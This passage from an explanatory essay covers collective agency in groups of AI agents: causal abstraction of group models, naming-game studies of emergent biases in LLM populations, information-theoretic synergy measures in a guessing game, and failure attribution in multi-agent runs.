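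In their main definition, an agent with a given goal always chooses the policy that serves that goal best, given what everything else in the model is doing. A rock would meet this definition if we gave it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in at least two situations.

They then ask whether a simpler model, with the group as a single agent, is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. We can test this as follows:

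1. Change something in the detailed model, such as an agent's payoffs. Work out the result and translate it into group terms.
2. Translate the change itself into group terms, and work out the result in the group model.
3. Compare the two results. The abstraction is valid if they agree for every change that has a translation.

In symbols, τ(M(y)) = M*(ω(y)), where M is the detailed model, M* is the group model, y is the change, τ translates results and ω translates changes. If the outcomes are random, the two sides must have the same probabilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld required a similar match for cellular automata, but only across different starting states. Here the match must also hold under interventions on the agents' policies or payoffs.

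Their first example is the actor-critic method, a common way of training AI systems by trial and error. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to get a high prediction and the critic to make an accurate one, so neither is trained to maximize the reward itself.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 70% of the time and action 2 leads to it 20% of the time. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. The critic's most accurate prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 2. The actor therefore chooses action 1, just as a single agent that wanted the reward would. The three researchers prove that this match holds whatever the probabilities are.

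The match matters for safety because the combined system has an incentive to influence the state, even though a standard test applied to the actor and the critic separately suggests that neither does. But the single-agent model contains no critic, so an engineer can't use it to work out what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

Agents that share a goal do not always form a collective agent. Suppose two agents each receive 2 points if both choose option X, 1 point if both choose option Y, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick X twice. Two separate agents may get stuck on Y, because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model is then invalid, but it becomes valid if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose X. So whether two agents count as one can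 depend on how each expects the other to respond.

### Three voting rules compared

The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from pollution in her own country but suffers from pollution worldwide, and each country votes on how much to pollute. In the group model, each country is a single agent with preferences of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' preferences, using 1,000 sets of changes for training and another 500 for testing.

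They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the pollution level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the country picks the middle vote. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline in the table always predicts the pollution level without any changes to citizens' preferences.

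| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Average error, country as agent | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is unsurprising, because the sum of citizens' benefits that a country maximizes has the same mathematical form as one citizen's benefit. The abstraction is therefore exact, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent with preferences of that form.

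Honest voting can't explain the difference between the rules. A citizen who might become dictator has no reason to misreport her preferences either, yet the group model does worst under the dictator rule. It fails there because the outcome depends on which citizen each country happens to pick. Once the log shows who the five dictators are, the outcome follows from their preferences, and treating each country as a single agent with settled preferences makes the prediction worse. In such a case, the colleague would be right to drop the group description.

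Showing that a group model is a valid abstraction means showing that it agrees with the detailed model, so anyone with the detailed model could in principle get the same facts without it. That supports him. But a valid abstraction also undercuts his claim that the group description is only a label for what the members did, because it correctly predicts what would happen under a range of changes, including ones nobody has tried. If explaining an outcome means saying what would have changed it, then the group model explains the outcome, even though it is dispensable as a source of facts.

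*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives three reasons to use a collective-level model. Researchers may be unable to simulate new changes to the detailed system, the calculations may take too much computing power, or the researchers may want to know how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy. The first reason hardly applies to an engineer who has the agents' weights, because she can simulate new changes, and faster computers would weaken the second. The third would remain, because how a country reacts is a question about a group. Even if she simulated every citizen, she would still have to add up their votes to find out what the country did.

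## Language models that settle on a shared word

An engineer writes the rule that turns a panel's votes into a verdict. Groups of language models can also settle on a common practice without such a rule, because each agent adjusts to the partners it happens to meet. Researchers study this with the naming game, which they have also run with human players. They have now used the way a single model chooses words to derive which word a group will adopt.

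In the version for language models, a program repeats these steps:

1. It picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents store the two words and the result in memory. An agent remembers its last five encounters and forgets older ones.

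Each agent is given a prompt that describes a two-player game and must answer what Player 1 should choose. The prompt never mentions a group, so no agent is trying to establish a word for everyone, and none can see which word is most common in the group.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli first found that groups of language model agents can develop a bias that their members don't show on their own (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024). They began with groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. With three of the four models they tried, the whole group was using one letter within 15 rounds (a round has as many encounters as there are agents). They then cut the list to Q and M. Agents with empty memories chose the two letters about equally often, but groups settled on M more often than on Q.

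They traced this bias in one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. By the third encounter, an agent's choice depends on how the first two went:

| First two encounters | Third choice | If that letter is M | If that letter is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed twice, with a different letter each time | Repeat its latest letter | 54.9% | 15.2% |
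| Failed, then matched | Repeat the matching letter | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched, then failed with the same letter | Switch to the partner's letter | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Matched twice on the same letter | Repeat it | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Every row favours M. If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. The eight memories are about equally common at this stage, and averaging over them gives M a 56.3% chance. M's lead then grows because agents meet more and more partners who say M.

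Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. They pointed out that the simulation made agents keep only the last word that had matched, which favours agreement from the start. They also gave the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and recognised that repeating a successful word is a good move. The models might therefore be reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

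Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they queried responded that it was facing a single opponent. If agents stuck to the first word that worked, different pairs would stick to different words, and the group would never agree. Familiarity with the game also doesn't explain why groups of apparently neutral agents favour one letter.

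This dispute matters for what the experiments can tell us about human societies, but much less for whether anyone can derive the group's behaviour from that of its members. A model's habits may well come from its training data, but researchers can still measure them and work out what a group of agents with those habits will do.

### Measuring every choice

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) did this for four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They used eleven word pairs, such as her/his and short/tall, from a benchmark that tests language models for social stereotypes.

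With two words to choose from, an encounter between two agents has four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. They call the full list of probabilities the model's policy. A program can then simulate an agent by looking up its memory in the list and drawing a word at random with the listed probabilities. Because the program doesn't have to run the model, it can simulate groups of many thousands of agents.

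The approach depends on the list matching what the model does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, compared 64 of Phi-4's listed probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each memory. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to by chance. They also ran groups of live models on three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations.

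In groups of 24, the group's preference departed from its members' first choices in three ways:

- **Amplification.** Llama agents initially lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settle on "Mexican" even more often than this would suggest.
- **Creation.** GPT-4o agents have no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favour "African".
- **Reversal.** Llama agents initially prefer "straight" to "gay", but their groups settle on "gay".

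Models that look alike individually can also behave differently in groups. All four models have nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents favour "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favour "his".

Larger groups are more predictable. With GPT-4o, "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of three agents, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and always in groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely by model and word pair. Two agents are enough for Llama on short/tall, while for Qwen on Black/White, chance still matters in groups of up to about 10,000. Llama's reversal on straight/gay appears only in groups of six or more. In a summary of the work, NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, writes that groups using the same model for the same task can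 reach opposite outcomes just because one is bigger.

### From one agent's choices to the group's word

To explain why large groups are so predictable, Flint and colleagues wrote equations for an infinitely large group. Physicists call this a mean-field theory, because it replaces an agent's particular partners with the average over the whole group. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Its rate of change is

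dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

We can build up the right-hand side as follows:

1. If any agent can meet any other, a random encounter brings together an agent with memory i and one with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ.
2. The policy gives the probability q that an agent with a certain memory says the first word. Both agents say it with probability q(i)q(j), and both say the second word with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). The two kinds of mismatch have probabilities q(i)(1 − q(j)) and (1 − q(i))q(j).
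3. Each of these four results turns memory i into one particular new memory. This gives Pₖ(i, j), the probability that the agent ends up with memory k.
4. Adding up all the pairs gives the rate at which agents arrive at memory k. Every encounter also takes an agent out of its old memory, which accounts for the −xₖ. (An agent whose memory stays the same counts as leaving and coming back.)

Each of the 1,365 memories has one such equation. Every agent starts with an empty memory, and from that starting point the equations determine the shares at every later time.

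A simpler game shows how such a calculation can reverse the members' initial preference. Suppose that in each round every agent meets four partners, and that it says A in the next round if at least two of them said A. In the first round, each agent says A with a probability of 40%. If a share p of a very large group says A in one round, the share in the next is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

A's share therefore goes from 40% to 52%, 72%, 93% and then almost 100%. The agents start out preferring B, but all end up saying A because they break two-two ties in favor of A.

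If only 20% say A in the first round, the share falls to 18%, then 15%, and eventually to zero. The dividing line is about 23%. A group that starts anywhere above it will end up saying A, and this range of starting shares is called A's basin of attraction. The range below the line is B's basin.

Chance matters more in small groups. About 4% of groups of 24 agents would start below the line, with five or fewer saying A, and luck in later rounds could also change the outcome. Virtually no groups of 1,000 would start below it.

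For the real policies, the researchers tested whether agreement on each word would last. Suppose every agent remembers only "straight", and a few then acquire other memories. The consensus is stable if such departures die out. The largest eigenvalue of the equations near that consensus is negative when small departures shrink and positive when they can grow. For Llama, the 2025 preprint gives 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay". A large group of Llama agents therefore can't stay at "straight", even though each agent starts out preferring it.

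For the word pair her/his, both eigenvalues are negative in all four models, so either word could last. Which word wins depends on the basin the group enters as its memories fill up. Because the models respond differently to mixed memories, groups that start out nearly the same can enter different basins.

The equations also account for groups that never agree. Large groups of Llama agents keep using both "less" and "more", and the calculation shows that consensus on either word is unstable. But the equations do not give the group size at which an outcome becomes certain. The researchers had to find that by simulation.

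This is an unusually easy reduction in Nagel's sense, because the bridge law only requires counting. A group has a convention when at least 98% of its recent encounters have produced a match. The assumption that any agent can meet any other plays the same role here as the assumption that gas molecules are equally likely to move in any direction. The derivation doesn't explain why a model has its policy. Explaining that would take research on activations, which is still far from complete.

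### A bias that no member has?

Groups of GPT-4o agents favor "African" because of how individual agents choose once their memories are no longer empty. The researchers call an agent neutral if it shows no preference with an empty memory, but that is only one of 1,365 possible memories, and an agent has it only before its first encounter. A complete description of the individual has to include what it does with the other 1,364, so neutrality in this sense doesn't show that the group has a preference no member has.

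Flint Ashery and colleagues correctly wrote that the group's bias is not easy to deduce from agents in isolation, but the later work did deduce it, using probabilities that researchers had obtained by prompting one model at a time.

But nobody could do this just by looking through the list. Averaging all 1,365 probabilities wouldn't work either, because some memories are much more common than others, and how common each one is depends on what the other agents have been saying. An individual-level explanation therefore needs the whole policy and an account of who meets whom.

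This case supports the engineer's colleague. The explanation cites typical dispositions and relations between individuals, as Watkins required of a rock-bottom explanation. There is also good evidence that different dispositions change the outcome. In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, an agent's preference is fixed regardless of what it remembers. According to Flint and colleagues, groups of such agents amplify their members' bias but never create or reverse one. The game also cannot explain why Phi-4 groups favour "her" and GPT-4o groups favour "his", since only the policies differed.

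A holist can reply that the colleague's explanation still relies on the group, since the variables in the equations are shares of a population and no term refers to any particular agent. Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on all these experiments, takes a similar view in his blog post *AI: the swarm is here* (2026). He cites the physicist Philip Anderson's slogan "more is different" and expects large groups of agents to acquire new capacities at certain sizes. He says these capacities would be products of interaction but would still "require us to study the population as a system in its own right".

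Ferrarotti, Campedelli, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that analysing agents or their environment in isolation can't fully explain collective behaviour. The colleague can agree, because he never proposed to leave out the interactions. He could also accept the two rules that make up their formal model, one for how each agent updates its internal state and one for what information passes between agents.

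The holist has a better argument in the runs with 1,000 GPT-4o agents. "African" won every time, although different agents met in a different order in each run. A log of one run would show who persuaded whom, but none of those encounters was necessary for the result. Under List and Spiekermann's test, this regularity calls for a group-level explanation because it survives changes in the individual facts.

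With three agents, the details of the interactions matter much more. "White" won about 40% of the time, and an explanation of why it won in a particular run would have to include which agents met first and what they said. So how useful the log is depends on the size of the group, even with the same model and the same words.

The 23% dividing line in the simpler game is useful in the same way as the geometry of Putnam's peg. It follows from the agents' rule by arithmetic but isn't part of the rule. An engineer who knows it can make the group say B by getting the first-round share below 23%, without changing the rule.

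Which description explains the winning word therefore depends on the question. The models' policies explain why groups of one model settle on a different word from groups of another model with similar first choices. Large groups of the same model keep settling on the same word because the words' shares usually move into one basin and chance is too weak to push them out.

### Who meets whom

The agents' policies alone do not determine the outcome. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents with the same policies on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o.

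One of the word pairs was she/he. When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with larger groups. When each agent had just four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Someone who had measured the agents perfectly but didn't know who met whom would have predicted the wrong word.

The network connecting a group can also determine whether its members agree. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on "old" or "young" when any agent could meet any other, but they always settled on one of the two words when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the researchers gave every agent new neighbours before each encounter, the groups again failed to agree. Agreement therefore depended on agents repeatedly meeting the same neighbours, not just on having four at a time.

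Agents with fixed neighbours influence each other repeatedly, so their memories become correlated. The chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j is no longer xᵢxⱼ, and the mean-field equations fail. A simulation that follows each agent and its neighbours still gives the right answer, so an individualist can handle these cases if he counts the network among the relations between individuals. The share of agents in each memory state is no longer enough on its own, which counts against the holist's preferred variables.

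### How far the result carries

Two other teams have carried out similar derivations. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues told each agent what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For nearly all of them, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion follows one formula:

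P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias. The formula, which also describes magnets, predicts when a group can get stuck with the opinion its members are biased against. If β is 2, this can happen as long as the bias is smaller than about 0.27. Experiments with groups that started on the side they were biased against agreed well with the prediction.

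These agents had no memory of earlier rounds, but the group's past still affected their opinions. Two groups with identical members could hold opposite opinions because each had once contained many stubborn supporters of the opinion it now held. De Marzo and colleagues aptly call this collective memory, but a log of individual agents would still capture it, since the past survives only in the opinions the agents hold now. The share of supporters in the group also affects agents more directly here than in the naming game, because each agent's prompt includes everyone's opinions.

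In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to explain consensus using just two numbers. In their game, an agent hears a word and answers yes to accept it or no to reject it. They measured how often agents say yes to a word already on their list (π) and to a new one (φ), and derived that a large group moves towards agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 is greater than zero.

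The formula is only a rough guide to how the groups behaved. With the most random setting for Phi-3, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, so the formula gives −0.18, but groups of 150 agents still agreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, φ also fell as the group became more orderly. So an agent's average behaviour can depend on the state of its group, which is a reason to prefer a complete policy.

A complete policy can be listed only in very simple settings. With ten words instead of two, an agent that remembers five encounters could have about ten billion possible memories. With free text, no list could cover them all. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents also gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that their members lacked at the start, and larger groups were again more predictable than smaller ones, but the researchers had not yet established whether reversals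 also occur in this version.

All the agents in each group also ran the same model, and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers warn that a model's choices in this game may not carry over to more natural conversations. The agents on the July 2026 message board, for instance, developed their conventions while writing freely to one another about a task. Mean-field equations might describe how one of those conventions spread, but someone would first have to decide what in the agents' writing counts as following it.

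## A guessing game: measuring from logs whether a group is more than its members

Agents in the naming game succeed by choosing the same word, but psychologists have devised a game in which a group usually fails if all its members do the same thing. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011), the people in a group submitted numbers that together had to equal a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and after each round they all received the same feedback on the group's sum. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gave a version of this game to language models and used the logs to test whether a group's behaviour contains information that no single member's behaviour does.

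Riedl's main experiments used groups of ten agents, each guessing a whole number from 0 to 50. The only feedback was whether the sum of their guesses was "too high" or "too low". In a summary of the published version, Riedl (2026) uses a target of 55 to explain the difficulty. If every agent guesses 5, the sum of 50 is too low, and if every agent guesses 6, the sum of 60 is too high. Agents that all react alike will swing back and forth between the two. They would succeed if five stayed at 5 while the other five moved to 6, but no agent can see the others' guesses or knows how many others there are.

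Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- **Control.** The prompt explained the game, listed the agent's own past guesses and the feedback, and advised it to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Personas.** The prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music.
- **Personas and others.** The prompt also told each agent to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them.

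The last prompt asks for the behaviour the game requires, so any division of roles in those groups was not entirely spontaneous. The prompt also didn't help much, since success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But Riedl was mainly interested in how the groups coordinated.

### Information that neither agent has alone

His method starts from mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty of an outcome Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between X and Y is

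I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. If X matches a fair coin 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Now suppose that agents A and B each write down a 0 or a 1, and that we want to predict some outcome from what they wrote. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, distinguished three kinds of information that A and B can provide. In these examples, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

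| Outcome | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that A and B both wrote (they always agree) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A's bit (B's is unrelated) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Whether two unrelated bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The last row is the parity example. If A wrote 1, the outcome depends entirely on whether B wrote 0 or 1, which are equally likely. Someone who reads only one of the logs can therefore do no better than guess, but someone who reads both can predict the outcome perfectly.

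Most real cases mix the three kinds. Partial information decomposition splits the total into redundancy R, unique information U for each agent, and synergy S:

- I(A; Y) = R + U_A
- I(B; Y) = R + U_B
- I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

We can calculate the left-hand sides from data, but that leaves three equations with four unknowns, so we also need to define redundancy or one of the other terms. A common choice is to set R to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

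The choice of definition affects how much synergy is measured. Suppose a two-agent panel approves a change only if both agents vote yes, and each votes yes or no with equal probability. The two votes together provide 0.811 bits about the decision, and each alone provides 0.311. With the common definition, R is 0.311 bits and S is 0.5. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) use a definition based on how much someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote, and get a synergy of 0.311 bits for the same case. Even someone who knows every probability exactly must therefore choose a definition to say how much synergy there is.

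### From one round to the next

Riedl studies a group over time using time-delayed mutual information, which measures how well the present predicts the future. He subtracts a tenth of the target from each guess, classifies the result as high or low, and then applies two main criteria.

The first, emergence capacity, measures how much information two agents' current guesses together provide about both of their next guesses, beyond what either current guess provides alone. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median across those pairs.

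The second, the practical criterion, uses a variable V that describes the whole group, in this case the difference between the group's sum and the target. The score is

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in round t. The score is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate predictions added together.

Both criteria come from a theory that *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with parity. Suppose ten agents each write a random bit every round, except that the group's parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. No single agent's bit helps predict any agent's next bit or the group's next parity. But the group's current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about its next parity, so the practical score is 0.53.

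At the other extreme, suppose all ten agents always write the same bit, and this bit determines what they write next. The score is then 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy.

Small samples are also a problem, because two unrelated series nearly always look slightly related by chance. For one measure of synergy among three variables with L possible values each, *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) gives the average overestimate as roughly (L − 1)³/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of observations. For 20 rounds, the overestimate is about 0.04 bits with two values and 0.29 bits with three. This is one reason Riedl reduced each guess to high or low.

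He also compared the real logs with shuffled ones:

1. Calculate the score from the real log.
2. Rearrange the log to destroy the structure in question. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the group's sum but breaks up any lasting roles. Moving blocks of rounds to other positions breaks the link between earlier and later rounds.
3. Repeat the shuffle 200 times and see how often a shuffled log scores at least as high as the real one.
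4. To correct for bias, subtract the median shuffled score from the real score.

This makes luck a less likely explanation, but agents that ignore each other can still produce a positive score. Suppose A and B each repeat their own last bit in nearly every round and change it at unrelated times. Each agent's present bit provides about 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, and together they provide about 2. The common definition sets redundancy at 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though neither agent responds to the other. Williams and Beer's definition, which Riedl used in his main analysis, gives the same result. Moving blocks of rounds also breaks much of the link between each agent and its own past, so these two agents could still score above the shuffled baseline.

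Riedl tried to rule out such explanations by removing steady trends from each agent's guesses. In a stricter test, he also subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that followed the midpoint strategy and ignored everyone else.

### What the groups did

The evidence for synergy is clearer across many groups than in any one of them. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had scores significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But the bias-corrected scores were above zero more often than not, and this shift was statistically significant in all three conditions. An engineer with the log of one group could therefore rarely use this criterion to show that the group had synergy.

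Emergence capacity gave more positive results for single groups, but they depended on the method:

| | Control | Personas | Personas and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, with the other definition of redundancy and a different bias correction | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Three levels per guess, trends removed: above baseline? | yes | yes | no |
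| Three levels per guess, simulated agents subtracted: above baseline? | no | no | yes |

Agents that had to think about others thus showed the least synergy on the simpler tests but were the only ones to pass the strictest. Riedl takes the strictest test to isolate real coordination, which is reasonable. But when a result reverses with the baseline, whether a group counts as "more than the sum of its parts" depends heavily on the analyst's choice of baseline.

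The groups differed more clearly in other ways. The guesses of three agents together reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in the third condition. But adding a third agent to the best pair improved the prediction little or not at all, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups to alignment between pairs, which is largely redundant information. Agents in the third condition also differed most consistently from one another. One reasoned that if someone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

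Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better in the game, but neither alone predicted success. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished sooner, to keep longer games from distorting the comparison.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% of games, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75%, depending on the prompt. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles when, for example, a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not realise that the others' guesses had changed. He had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

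### What the individualist can accept

Synergy does not refute the engineer's colleague. In the parity example, he could never find what predicts the outcome by studying each agent's log separately, but the joint log contains all of it. Rosas and colleagues build this into their theory, which covers only group variables that add no predictive power once we know the complete state of the parts. They describe it as a theory of prediction, not of what can be explained. The colleague can derive the parity from the agents' bits, and he already counts relations between agents, such as A's bit differing from B's, among the facts about individuals.

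Synergy therefore refutes only an individualist who wants to explain the group by studying its members one at a time. In the parity example, neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, but each is a cause of it. If either agent alone had written the opposite bit, the outcome would have changed, and rerunning the agents with one bit altered would show this every time. So the holist can't conclude from that fact about prediction that the relation between the bits alone explains the outcome.

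This makes it harder for holists to use synergy as evidence. On List and Spiekermann's test, a group-level explanation is needed when a regularity survives changes in the facts about individuals. Parity changes whenever a single bit does. Redundant information is much more likely to survive, since if ten agents all carry the same information, nine still carry it after one changes. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile and redundancy as robust. So a group with a lot of synergy may be hard to understand one member at a time, but still be poorly suited to an explanation that leaves out who did what.

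Synergy in the data also doesn't show that any mechanism in the group involves more than two members at once. Suppose three agents choose between 0 and 1, and each tries to differ from the other two. At least two must choose the same number. If all three never match and the other six patterns are equally common, the total dependence among the agents is 0.415 bits, but the dependence within the three pairs adds up to only 0.245 bits. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of magnets to show that influences between pairs can produce a pattern that the dependence within pairs doesn't account for.

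The human version of the guessing game also supports the colleague. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players who took smaller steps whenever the feedback switched between "too high" and "too low", and otherwise kept their step size the same. The simulated players knew nothing about one another. Their groups needed 10.29 rounds on average, compared with 10.51 for human groups given the same kind of feedback. An individual rule and shared feedback were therefore enough to reproduce how quickly the human groups succeeded, although this doesn't prove that people follow the same rule.

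### Synergy without goals or beliefs

The practical criterion also gives positive scores for systems that have no goals. Rosas and colleagues applied it to pairs of shapes colliding in the Game of Life, using the types of shape present as the group variable, and got a score of 0.58. Ten simulated birds following three rules also scored positive at some settings, with the centre of the flock as the group variable. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds synergy in many common statistical models. A positive score for a group of agents is therefore not evidence that they share a goal.

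The result also depends on what an analyst counts as a part. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) treats the attention heads inside one language model (the components that draw on earlier words) as the parts and finds that synergy dominates in the middle layers. If synergy showed that a group was more than its agents, it would also show that agent 7 was more than its attention heads.

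Above all, a synergy score doesn't measure what a group believes. Suppose most of the engineer's twenty agents believe the test is rigged because they have all read the same complaint. On the summative reading, the group believes it too. But one agent's opinion is then a good guide to the others', so much of the information their opinions give about the group's next move is redundant, and there may be no synergy. Ten agents writing random bits with a persistent parity have a lot of synergy but no opinions. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for group belief on the summative reading. On other readings, someone would still have to specify which joint patterns count as a belief and what the belief is about.

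## Finding which agent caused a failure when the whole log is available

When a group of agents fails at its task, the engineer mainly wants to know which agent to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. It involves using the full log of a failed run to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. This tests individual-level explanation more directly than a synergy score does, because a correct answer consists of only one agent and one action.

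However, this test is stricter than the colleague's position requires. Failure attribution means naming a single agent at fault, while his explanations can involve several agents and the relations between them. Low scores alone would therefore not refute him, though high scores would support a stronger claim than he makes.

### The earliest correction that would have helped

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by a counterfactual:

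1. Take a failed run and pick a step at which an agent made a mistake.
2. Keep everything before that step, and replace the mistake with a correct action.
3. Adjust the later steps so that they are correct too.
4. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, choose the earliest.

Suppose a user asks three agents what four adult tickets to a museum cost. Their log reads as follows:

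1. The planner asks the searcher for the adult price.
2. The searcher opens the museum's page, which lists €18 for adults and €12 for children, and reports €12.
3. The calculator multiplies 12 by 4 and reports €48.
4. The planner submits €48.

The right answer is €72, which the same multiplication would have given if the searcher had reported €18. The calculator multiplied correctly and the planner's question was right, so the searcher caused the failure and step 2 is the decisive step.

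Suppose two agents have to buy a fence. The surveyor writes "length: 30", meaning metres. The buyer takes this to mean feet and orders about 9 metres of fence. Nobody had told them which unit to use. Either agent could have prevented the failure, the surveyor by writing "metres" or the buyer by asking. Both omissions pass the test, so the rule picks the surveyor, who acted first. But if the buyer had first posted a form with a blank for the length but no unit, the rule would pick the buyer for the same misunderstanding.

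The colleague can still explain the failure by saying that one agent wrote in metres and the other read in feet. His explanation mentions only individuals and a relation between them, but it doesn't single out either agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

Which agent gets blamed also depends on whether the later steps are adjusted. If the calculator had multiplied wrongly as well, correcting the searcher alone would not have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error in a way that corrects the calculator too, so the searcher gets all the blame. If the other agents instead act as they really would have, correcting either agent alone is not enough, so no step is decisive.

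### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, many of which required searching the web. In 126 runs, an algorithm put together a team for the question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people, and some of these logs have more than a hundred steps.

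Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one agent, one step and a reason. Each expert had doubts about 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the doubtful answers until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The annotation took about 84 hours in total. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. The experts worked from the logs and did not rerun the teams with a mistake corrected.

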